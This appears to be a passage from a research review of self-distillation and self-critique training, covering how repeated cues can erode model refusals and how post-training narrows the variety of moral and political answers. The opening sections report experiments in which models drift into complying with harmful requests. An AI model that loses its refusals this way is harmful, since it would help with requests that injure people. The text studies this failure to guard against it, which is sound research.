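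These figures represent bad cases because, for each run, the researchers chose the version of the model that scored highest for harmful compliance on a separate sample, leaving out versions whose answers had become nonsense. This is a reasonable way to show what can happen, but not how often an ordinary developer would run into it. The researchers tested two model families and acknowledge that larger models and other kinds of feedback might behave differently.

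### How a small shift can grow

An idealised example shows how repetition could turn a slight influence into a dominant one. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and a cue multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. The starting odds are 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101. After n rounds in which each student becomes the next teacher, the odds are

0.0101 × 1.5ⁿ

and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The table compares this with a weaker version, in which each round absorbs only half of the shift in log-odds, and with a teacher that stays fixed.

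| Rounds | Teacher updated, full effect | Teacher updated, half effect | Teacher fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 82% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 1.5% |

A developer who looked only at the first round would see the answer become half a percentage point more common and might reasonably ignore it. That would be fine if the teacher were fixed, because the shift ends once the student matches the teacher. But if the teacher is updated, the same cue acts again on a model that has already absorbed its earlier effects. This happens whether the answer is a prejudice or a sound minority view.

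The example assumes that the cue always multiplies the odds by the same amount, that the student fully matches the teacher in the first column, and that nothing else in training counteracts the change. Real training is more complicated. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an on-policy update to a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it, so the probability of a rare answer will tend to change slowly at first. A varying context could also raise the odds in some rounds and lower them in others. If the cue multiplied the odds by 1.5 in half of the rounds and divided them by 1.5 in the rest, the answer's probability would end at 1%, where it started.

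The example's most awkward assumption is that the cue makes the answer more likely from the start. In the experiment, however, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" did not make the original models comply more often. If training had only amplified the cues' initial effect on compliance, the models would have stayed safe. Training must have amplified something else, or the cues must have begun to affect the models differently as the models changed.

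Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. During training, the models' probabilities changed mainly in the first few tokens of each answer. Other researchers have found that safety training works largely by making a model begin with words of refusal. A cue might make those opening words a little less likely while the model still refuses in other words, so a count of refusals would not show the change. Repetition could then weaken the opening until the model no longer refused. "Do not help with my request" would have the opposite effect by making the usual opening even more likely. The explanation fits the measurements, but the researchers have not tested it, for example by holding the first tokens fixed.

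*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent evidence that the opening of an answer matters. Liu and colleagues studied on-policy distillation with a teacher prompted to refuse harmful requests, and found that the teacher was much less able to steer an answer back to safety once the student had written a long unsafe passage. They also found that about 8% of tokens carried over 80% of the training signal, and that roughly half of these tokens' signal came from changes irrelevant to safety, such as punctuation and function words. So even a relevant instruction has many unintended effects. They propose training on only the 2% or so of tokens that bear on safety, and report that this improved both safety and reasoning compared with training on every token.

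### What separates the successes from the failure

Updating the teacher is the factor with the most direct evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with "Excellent" but kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance did not rise. It also did not rise when they fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's 20 answers. These results match the last column of the table, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the frozen teacher kept supplying the same 20 safe answers while an updated teacher wrote new ones at every step.

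The favourable experiments mostly avoided fully updating the teacher. Wen, Liu and colleagues froze theirs after preparing it. PolicyAlign updated its teacher slowly, using a weighted average of the teacher's parameters (99%) and the student's (1%) at each step. After 50 steps, the original parameters still had a weight of about 61%. These small updates may have been useful, since they could partly explain why the trained models resisted attacks better than the original models did with the policy in their prompts. But Wu and colleagues' main experiments did not compare this slowly updated teacher with a frozen or fully updated one, so the evidence that updating is dangerous comes from cues unrelated to safety.

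A relevant context ought to be safer than an irrelevant one, and some experiments support this. PolicyAlign, for example, concentrates training on requests where the policy matters. With the same amount of training, Qwen2.5 7B resisted 87.6% of the attacks in one test after learning from these selected requests and 74.1% after learning from random ones.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) varied the context given to a fixed teacher on mathematics problems. One version of a small model learned from a reference solution to each problem, and another learned from a critique that repeated the model's own correct steps and rewrote only the faulty ones. The critique raised average accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for the reference solution. Training on the reference solution discouraged words throughout the model's answers, including correct ones,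 because the solution phrased the same steps differently. The exact gap is uncertain, since the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported each version's best score during training. Still, the result suggests that a model learns more from a critique of its own answer than from a reference solution. A constitution resembles the reference solution in that it can change the style of a whole answer to correct one judgment.

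Relevance alone cannot be the answer, however, because the simulated users in the on-policy runs responded to what Qwen3 had written and compliance still rose. In a few illustrative conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that an unrelated follow-up message, such as an arithmetic problem, produced almost no training signal, which seems to conflict with the effect of the owls. The two findings are compatible if a signal too small to notice in one update builds up over many. But the experiments used different models, prompts and learning rates, and nobody has tracked the same irrelevant message from a single update through a long run.

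The quality of the model's answers before training may matter too. Armandpour and colleagues tested two small models on reading comprehension and general knowledge, and compared the distillation signal with the change that would most improve a model's chance of answering correctly. The signal matched that change only weakly throughout, and even more weakly for answers that were already right, where much of the signal was noise. If the finding carries over, distilling from answers that are already good would correct little and could easily change the model by accident. The two models that began by refusing were in this situation. PolicyAlign's filter is designed to avoid it by discarding requests on which the policy makes little difference.

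Compliance climbed as training continued, so the number of rounds clearly matters within a run, but it does not distinguish the good results from the bad ones. The off-policy runs with "Excellent" reached their reported levels after 80 to 120 updates, or four to six passes through the 20 requests. Wen, Liu and colleagues used 186 updates and improved their model. Each of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' updates relied on a single answer, while each PolicyAlign update averaged over a batch of 128 requests, which might cancel out some accidental shifts. None of these experiments tested this by varying the batch size.

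Because refusals disappeared gradually, an outside check could stop a run before it went wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use one for this purpose. Their altered models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have missed the loss of refusals. Building an outside standard into the training has had mixed results. When Wen, Liu and colleagues also scored each answer with a separate reward model, the safety figure on BeaverTails-V rose from 77.8 to 84.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B but fell from 90.5 to 83.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

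Checking refusals is comparatively easy because people largely agree about which requests a model should refuse. If a cue instead slightly biases the model towards mercy over fairness, then after enough rounds the model might choose mercy in every dilemma where the two conflict. Its scores on refusals, mathematics and instruction-following could stay the same. To detect the change, a developer would have to ask the model the same contested questions before and after training and compare the range of its answers.

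## Measurements of diversity in moral answers

To find out whether training has narrowed a model's moral answers, a developer has to decide what kind of variety to measure. She could ask one model the same question many times and see how much its answers differ, put the question to several models and compare their answers, or compare a model's answers with the spread of opinion among people. These measures can change independently, so narrowing on one doesn't establish narrowing on the others.

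### A 98% answer to a 60–40 question

Suppose 60% of people think Thomson's bystander may throw the switch and 40% think he may not, while a model says he may in 98% of its answers. No single answer would look wrong, because both verdicts are defensible. But the model's distribution of answers is 38 percentage points from the human one, measured by total variation distance. This common measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages (here, half of 38 + 38). Two of the model's answers also differ from each other only about 4% of the time (2 × 0.98 × 0.02), whereas two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time.

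The table applies the measures to four imaginary groups of ten models. Distances are in percentage points.

| Ten models | Two answers from one model differ | Answers from two models differ | Distance of one model from people | Distance of the whole group from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each permits the act 98% of the time | 4% | 4% | 38 | 38 |
| Six always permit it and four always forbid it | 0% | 53% | 40 or 60 | 0 |
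| Each permits it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Each permits it 40% of the time | 48% | 48% | 20 | 20 |

In the second group, each model has a settled view and the models disagree with one another, much as people do. The group as a whole matches human opinion exactly, but repeatedly questioning one model would reveal no variety. The third group also matches human opinion, but only because each model changes its verdict from one conversation to the next. The last group's answers are as varied as people's, but the proportions are reversed.

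### Preference training and model collapse

Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human preferences made a model's answers less varied, both across repeated answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains how this can happen when people disagree. In a simple case with two possible answers, preference training settles on probabilities proportional to

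π₀(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, p(y) is the share of people who prefer it, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If the model began evenly divided and β is 0.1, the answer that 60% of people prefer ends up with 0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or 98%, of the probability. This is the same sharpening that a coherence sampler produces by raising probabilities to a high power. If β were 1, the model would end at 60%.

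Training on generated text can also narrow a model's answers. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare material disappeared first, in a process they called model collapse. A minority moral view could disappear in the same way. If 1% of a model's answers express the view and the next model learns only from 100 of those answers, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none expresses it, in which case later models have no examples of the view to learn from.

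Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this result depends on discarding the original data. Their models did not collapse when they kept the real data and added each round's generated text to it. Keeping the data prevents a view from vanishing from the training set, but the view may still become rarer. If one of 100 original answers expresses it and nine rounds each add 100 answers that don't, its share falls to 1 in 1,000. A loop that trains only on a model's latest output is more like Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. But self-critique loops also select or revise the output, so they might lose rare views faster or slower than training on unedited output would.

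### Similar answers from different models

The best-known comparison across models uses open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 such requests from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

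Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request tend to share a topic, a length and a tone even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs used for Jiang and colleagues' figures exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

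Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of it. About 90% of the answers they examined from Jiang and colleagues' models compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so without human answers it is unclear whether the models' answers vary less than people's. Neither study tested moral questions, where agreement between models could also mean that they have converged on the better answer.

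### Moral and political answers

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's verdicts on moral dilemmas with those of a panel of models and found an average difference of 22 percentage points. The difference rose to 31 points on dilemmas where people were far from consensus, so the models matched human opinion worst where several answers are most likely to be reasonable. The models' explanations also relied on few values, with the ten most common making up 81.6% of the total. These results describe finished models, so they do not show whether training caused the gap.

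*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with versions that had also gone through post-training (everything developers do after pretraining). It used 59 questions about economic opinion from a Pew survey of Americans. In one test, the models answered as survey participants, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the models estimated what percentage of people chose each option. The table gives the average distance from the human results, in percentage points, for the whole public and six groups within it.

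| Model | Counted answers: pretrained | Counted answers: post-trained | Stated estimate: pretrained | Stated estimate: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Post-training moved the counted answers much further from human opinion, even though the researchers used a sampling setting meant to encourage variety. The post-trained models' errors were about as large as the 38 points in the imaginary example. But economic questions may not be representative of moral ones, and the survey was several years older than the models.

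Post-training may change which answer a model favours as well as how strongly it favours it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The paper argues that greater certainty does not explain this, because a model that had only become more certain would still choose people's most common answer as often as before.

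Some studies found little or no narrowing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how repetitive models' value-laden arguments on public issues were. For most models, variety was slightly lower or about the same after alignment training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), the post-trained models expressed the widest range of values and the pretrained ones the narrowest.

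These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because researchers can count either the verdicts a model reaches or the considerations it mentions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a pretrained model with its post-trained version on 84 political prompts. The pretrained model took a side, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The post-trained version typically acknowledged that the issue was complex, then listed several perspectives. Post-training would seem to have reduced the variety of positions the model took but increased the variety of perspectives within each answer.

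### Which part of training narrows the answers

A narrow range of answers in a finished model is weak evidence against any particular training loop, because ordinary post-training also narrows the range. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) preregistered its predictions and measured variety at successive stages of one standard post-training sequence. Variety fell after training on example answers, again after preference training, and again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

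Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that diversity depended on the training data as well as the method. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version that reasons before answering first learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. That stage removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety, and preference training removed only another 4%. The version that answers directly learned from a wider range of sources, and it lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in preference training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model preserved 93% of the variety, though its rewards had little to do with values.

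The reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Its answers had become similar in meaning, but they still sometimes contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. On tasks with correct answers, they could separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. Doing the same for moral answers would require agreement on which answers are wrong.

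*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tests self-distillation more directly. It compares the same models trained on science questions with either ordinary reinforcement learning or self-distillation, in which the teacher could see one of the student's own correct answers. The table shows how many questions the models got right on a single attempt, and how many they got right at least once in 16 attempts.

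| Training | Single attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models did better on a single attempt but gained much less from further attempts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, so in theory it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. A teacher that has been given one correct answer assigns higher probability to similar answers, and most of the answers it is given are of the common kind.

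The formula from Nicolicioiu and colleagues shows how quickly self-distillation could remove a minority answer. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, and seeing an example of either answer multiplies the teacher's odds of giving that answer by six. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, one round of self-distillation raises the common answer from 60% to 68%. If the student then becomes the teacher and supplies the examples for each new round, three more rounds raise it to 80%, 92% and 98%. These later figures are an extrapolation, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues proved the formula only for a fixed teacher. But in a small simulation with an updated teacher, their model collapsed onto the one of two equally good options that it had slightly favoured at the start.

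The experiment used questions with correct answers and gave the teacher an answer rather than a constitution, so the result may not hold for moral training. The mechanism could still apply, because a constitution may also resemble some acceptable answers more than others.

The evidence about self-critique and consistency training is less direct, because neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Grief-Albert and colleagues separated them from the rest of post-training. Constitutional AI includes a stage of preference training, so any narrowing it causes could come from that stage rather than from the critiques. To separate the two, a researcher could give two copies of a model the same preference training, using people's rankings for one and the model's own for the other, and then ask both copies the same contested questions many times.

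Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each answer and found that models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. A model that ranks its own answers may therefore keep rewarding one of several good answers for reasons that people do not share.

Consistency training is designed to remove some variety, by making a model give the same verdict on different wordings of a dilemma. Rewarding a model according to its own judgements can also standardise style. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament, most stylistic changes went in the same direction under all five ethical theories.

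### Consulting other models

If a model's only critic is itself, it gets no feedback from a source that makes different mistakes. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested how much this matters, using small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone, then groups of three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar from photographs, review machine-learning papers, look for sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast the results of the 2026 World Cup.

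On all four tasks, the consensus of a mixed group was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. For the jar, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. The researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model on the jar and the papers, and discussion did not reliably improve their answers. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did no better than a vote.

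But mixing models doesn't make up for a lack of competence. On three of the four tasks, the average of the best family's independent answers was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus. Nobody could have known in advance which family would be best. Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's was best at reviewing papers. With a moral dilemma, nobody could check which was best even afterwards. Models from different families may also be less independent than they look, given how similar Jiang and colleagues found their answers.

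Discussion can reduce diversity. When the models privately rated the sabotage cases again after their discussions, 417 of 447 ratings repeated the agreed number exactly. This is an improvement if the agreed number is more accurate. On a dilemma that divides people 60–40, the same process could reduce several reasonable positions to one. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told the models to seek consensus, so researchers adapting the experiment to moral questions might instead ask the models to find errors in each other's arguments and report any remaining disagreement.

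### A settled view or a fair sample

Whether narrowing is a fault is debatable. Someone who has reached reflective equilibrium about the bystander case gives the same verdict each time she is asked. A model that gave the opposite verdict four times in ten would, by chance, give conflicting advice to people who asked the same question. On this view, a model whose answers become more uniform may just have settled on a verdict. Matching human opinion also doesn't show that a model's answers are valid. If 40% of a population held a prejudice, a model that matched the population would express it in 40% of its answers.

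Others object that a widely used model can influence a debate more than one person can. When Thomson changed her mind, other philosophers went on disagreeing with her. A model that gives millions of users the same verdict could make a reasonable minority view much harder to encounter. If Scanlon is right that conflicting equilibria can be equally justified, even a model that had reached one of them would mislead its users by presenting it as the only reasonable position.

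The defence of settled views also depends on reflection having settled them. Preference training can make a model give the answer favoured by a 60% majority 98% of the time without any reflection, so a stable answer is poor evidence of equilibrium. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the most decisive on moral dilemmas, and suggested that preference training was the likely reason.

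*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could represent disagreement. A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers within a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate. A model with steerable pluralism can answer from a particular outlook when asked. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer about as often as people in some population do.

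Only distributional pluralism conflicts directly with having a settled view on a divisive question. A model could agree with Thomson that the bystander may not throw the switch, and add that many people disagree because throwing it would save four more lives. It could also make the utilitarian case on request without changing its own verdict. If people reasonably disagree, this kind of answer seems better than an unexplained verdict or a random one.

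Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that models can do part of this. Two of the three post-trained models were worse than their pretrained versions at reproducing the spread of opinion, but better at estimating it. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, was off by an average of 14.2 points. A model can therefore give uniform answers and still estimate how much people disagree. But estimating how many people hold a view is easier than explaining why they hold it. Overton pluralism also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, which is a moral judgment.

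### Remedies and their costs

Using a less heavily trained model preserves variety but usually lowers quality. Karouzos and colleagues found that fully post-trained models lost 63% of the pretrained model's variety in stories, but a judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Models post-trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

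Changing the prompt is an easier way to get more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors in six ways, one of which was to have the model write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good. Prompting seems able to make a model's less common ideas more frequent, but this study provides little evidence that it restores ideas that training has removed.

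*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested another remedy, DMP, which steers a model with profiles of the values people bring to dilemmas. DMP reduced the average distance from human verdicts from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. Of these remedies, it improved fit on moral questions the most. However, it requires good data about people, and it would reproduce their prejudices as closely as their reasonable disagreements.

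Developers can also train a model on survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that training on one topic improved the fit to human opinion on nearly every other topic tested. But the training used multiple-choice answers, and the model's free-form answers did not noticeably change. A developer who checked only the survey scores could wrongly conclude that she had restored a range of views in the free-form answers too.

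Training a model to represent a particular group has a different drawback. In a case study in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), models trained on Democrats' or Republicans' survey opinions judged personal conflicts posted online. Each model argued for the side favored by the opinions in its training data on the most similar survey question. Steering can also exaggerate the differences between groups. These differences were about twice as large as in reality when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models to answer as members of different groups.

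Other remedies change the training objective. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studied a small model learning mathematics from larger ones. It found that on-policy distillation made the student's next-token probabilities less spread out, mainly because the loss used the divergence KL(student ‖ teacher) rather than KL(teacher ‖ student). Switching to the second might therefore help, but more spread-out next-token probabilities don't reliably lead to more varied answers. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' science experiments, the self-distilled models had more spread-out next-token probabilities than the models trained by reinforcement learning, yet solved fewer additional questions on repeated attempts.

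Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tried rewarding variety directly, in a task where a model had to find a path through a graph. Each path passed through words of one kind, such as birds or fruits. A bonus for using different kinds of path made the model's solutions more varied and helped it solve harder graphs. Showing a self-distillation teacher more varied examples did not have this effect. The bonus worked because the researchers could check that every rewarded path was valid and could tell exactly when two paths differed. For moral answers, a developer would have to judge for herself which answers are acceptable and when two answers differ. A bonus for variety alone would reward a model for including a defense of cruelty among its answers.
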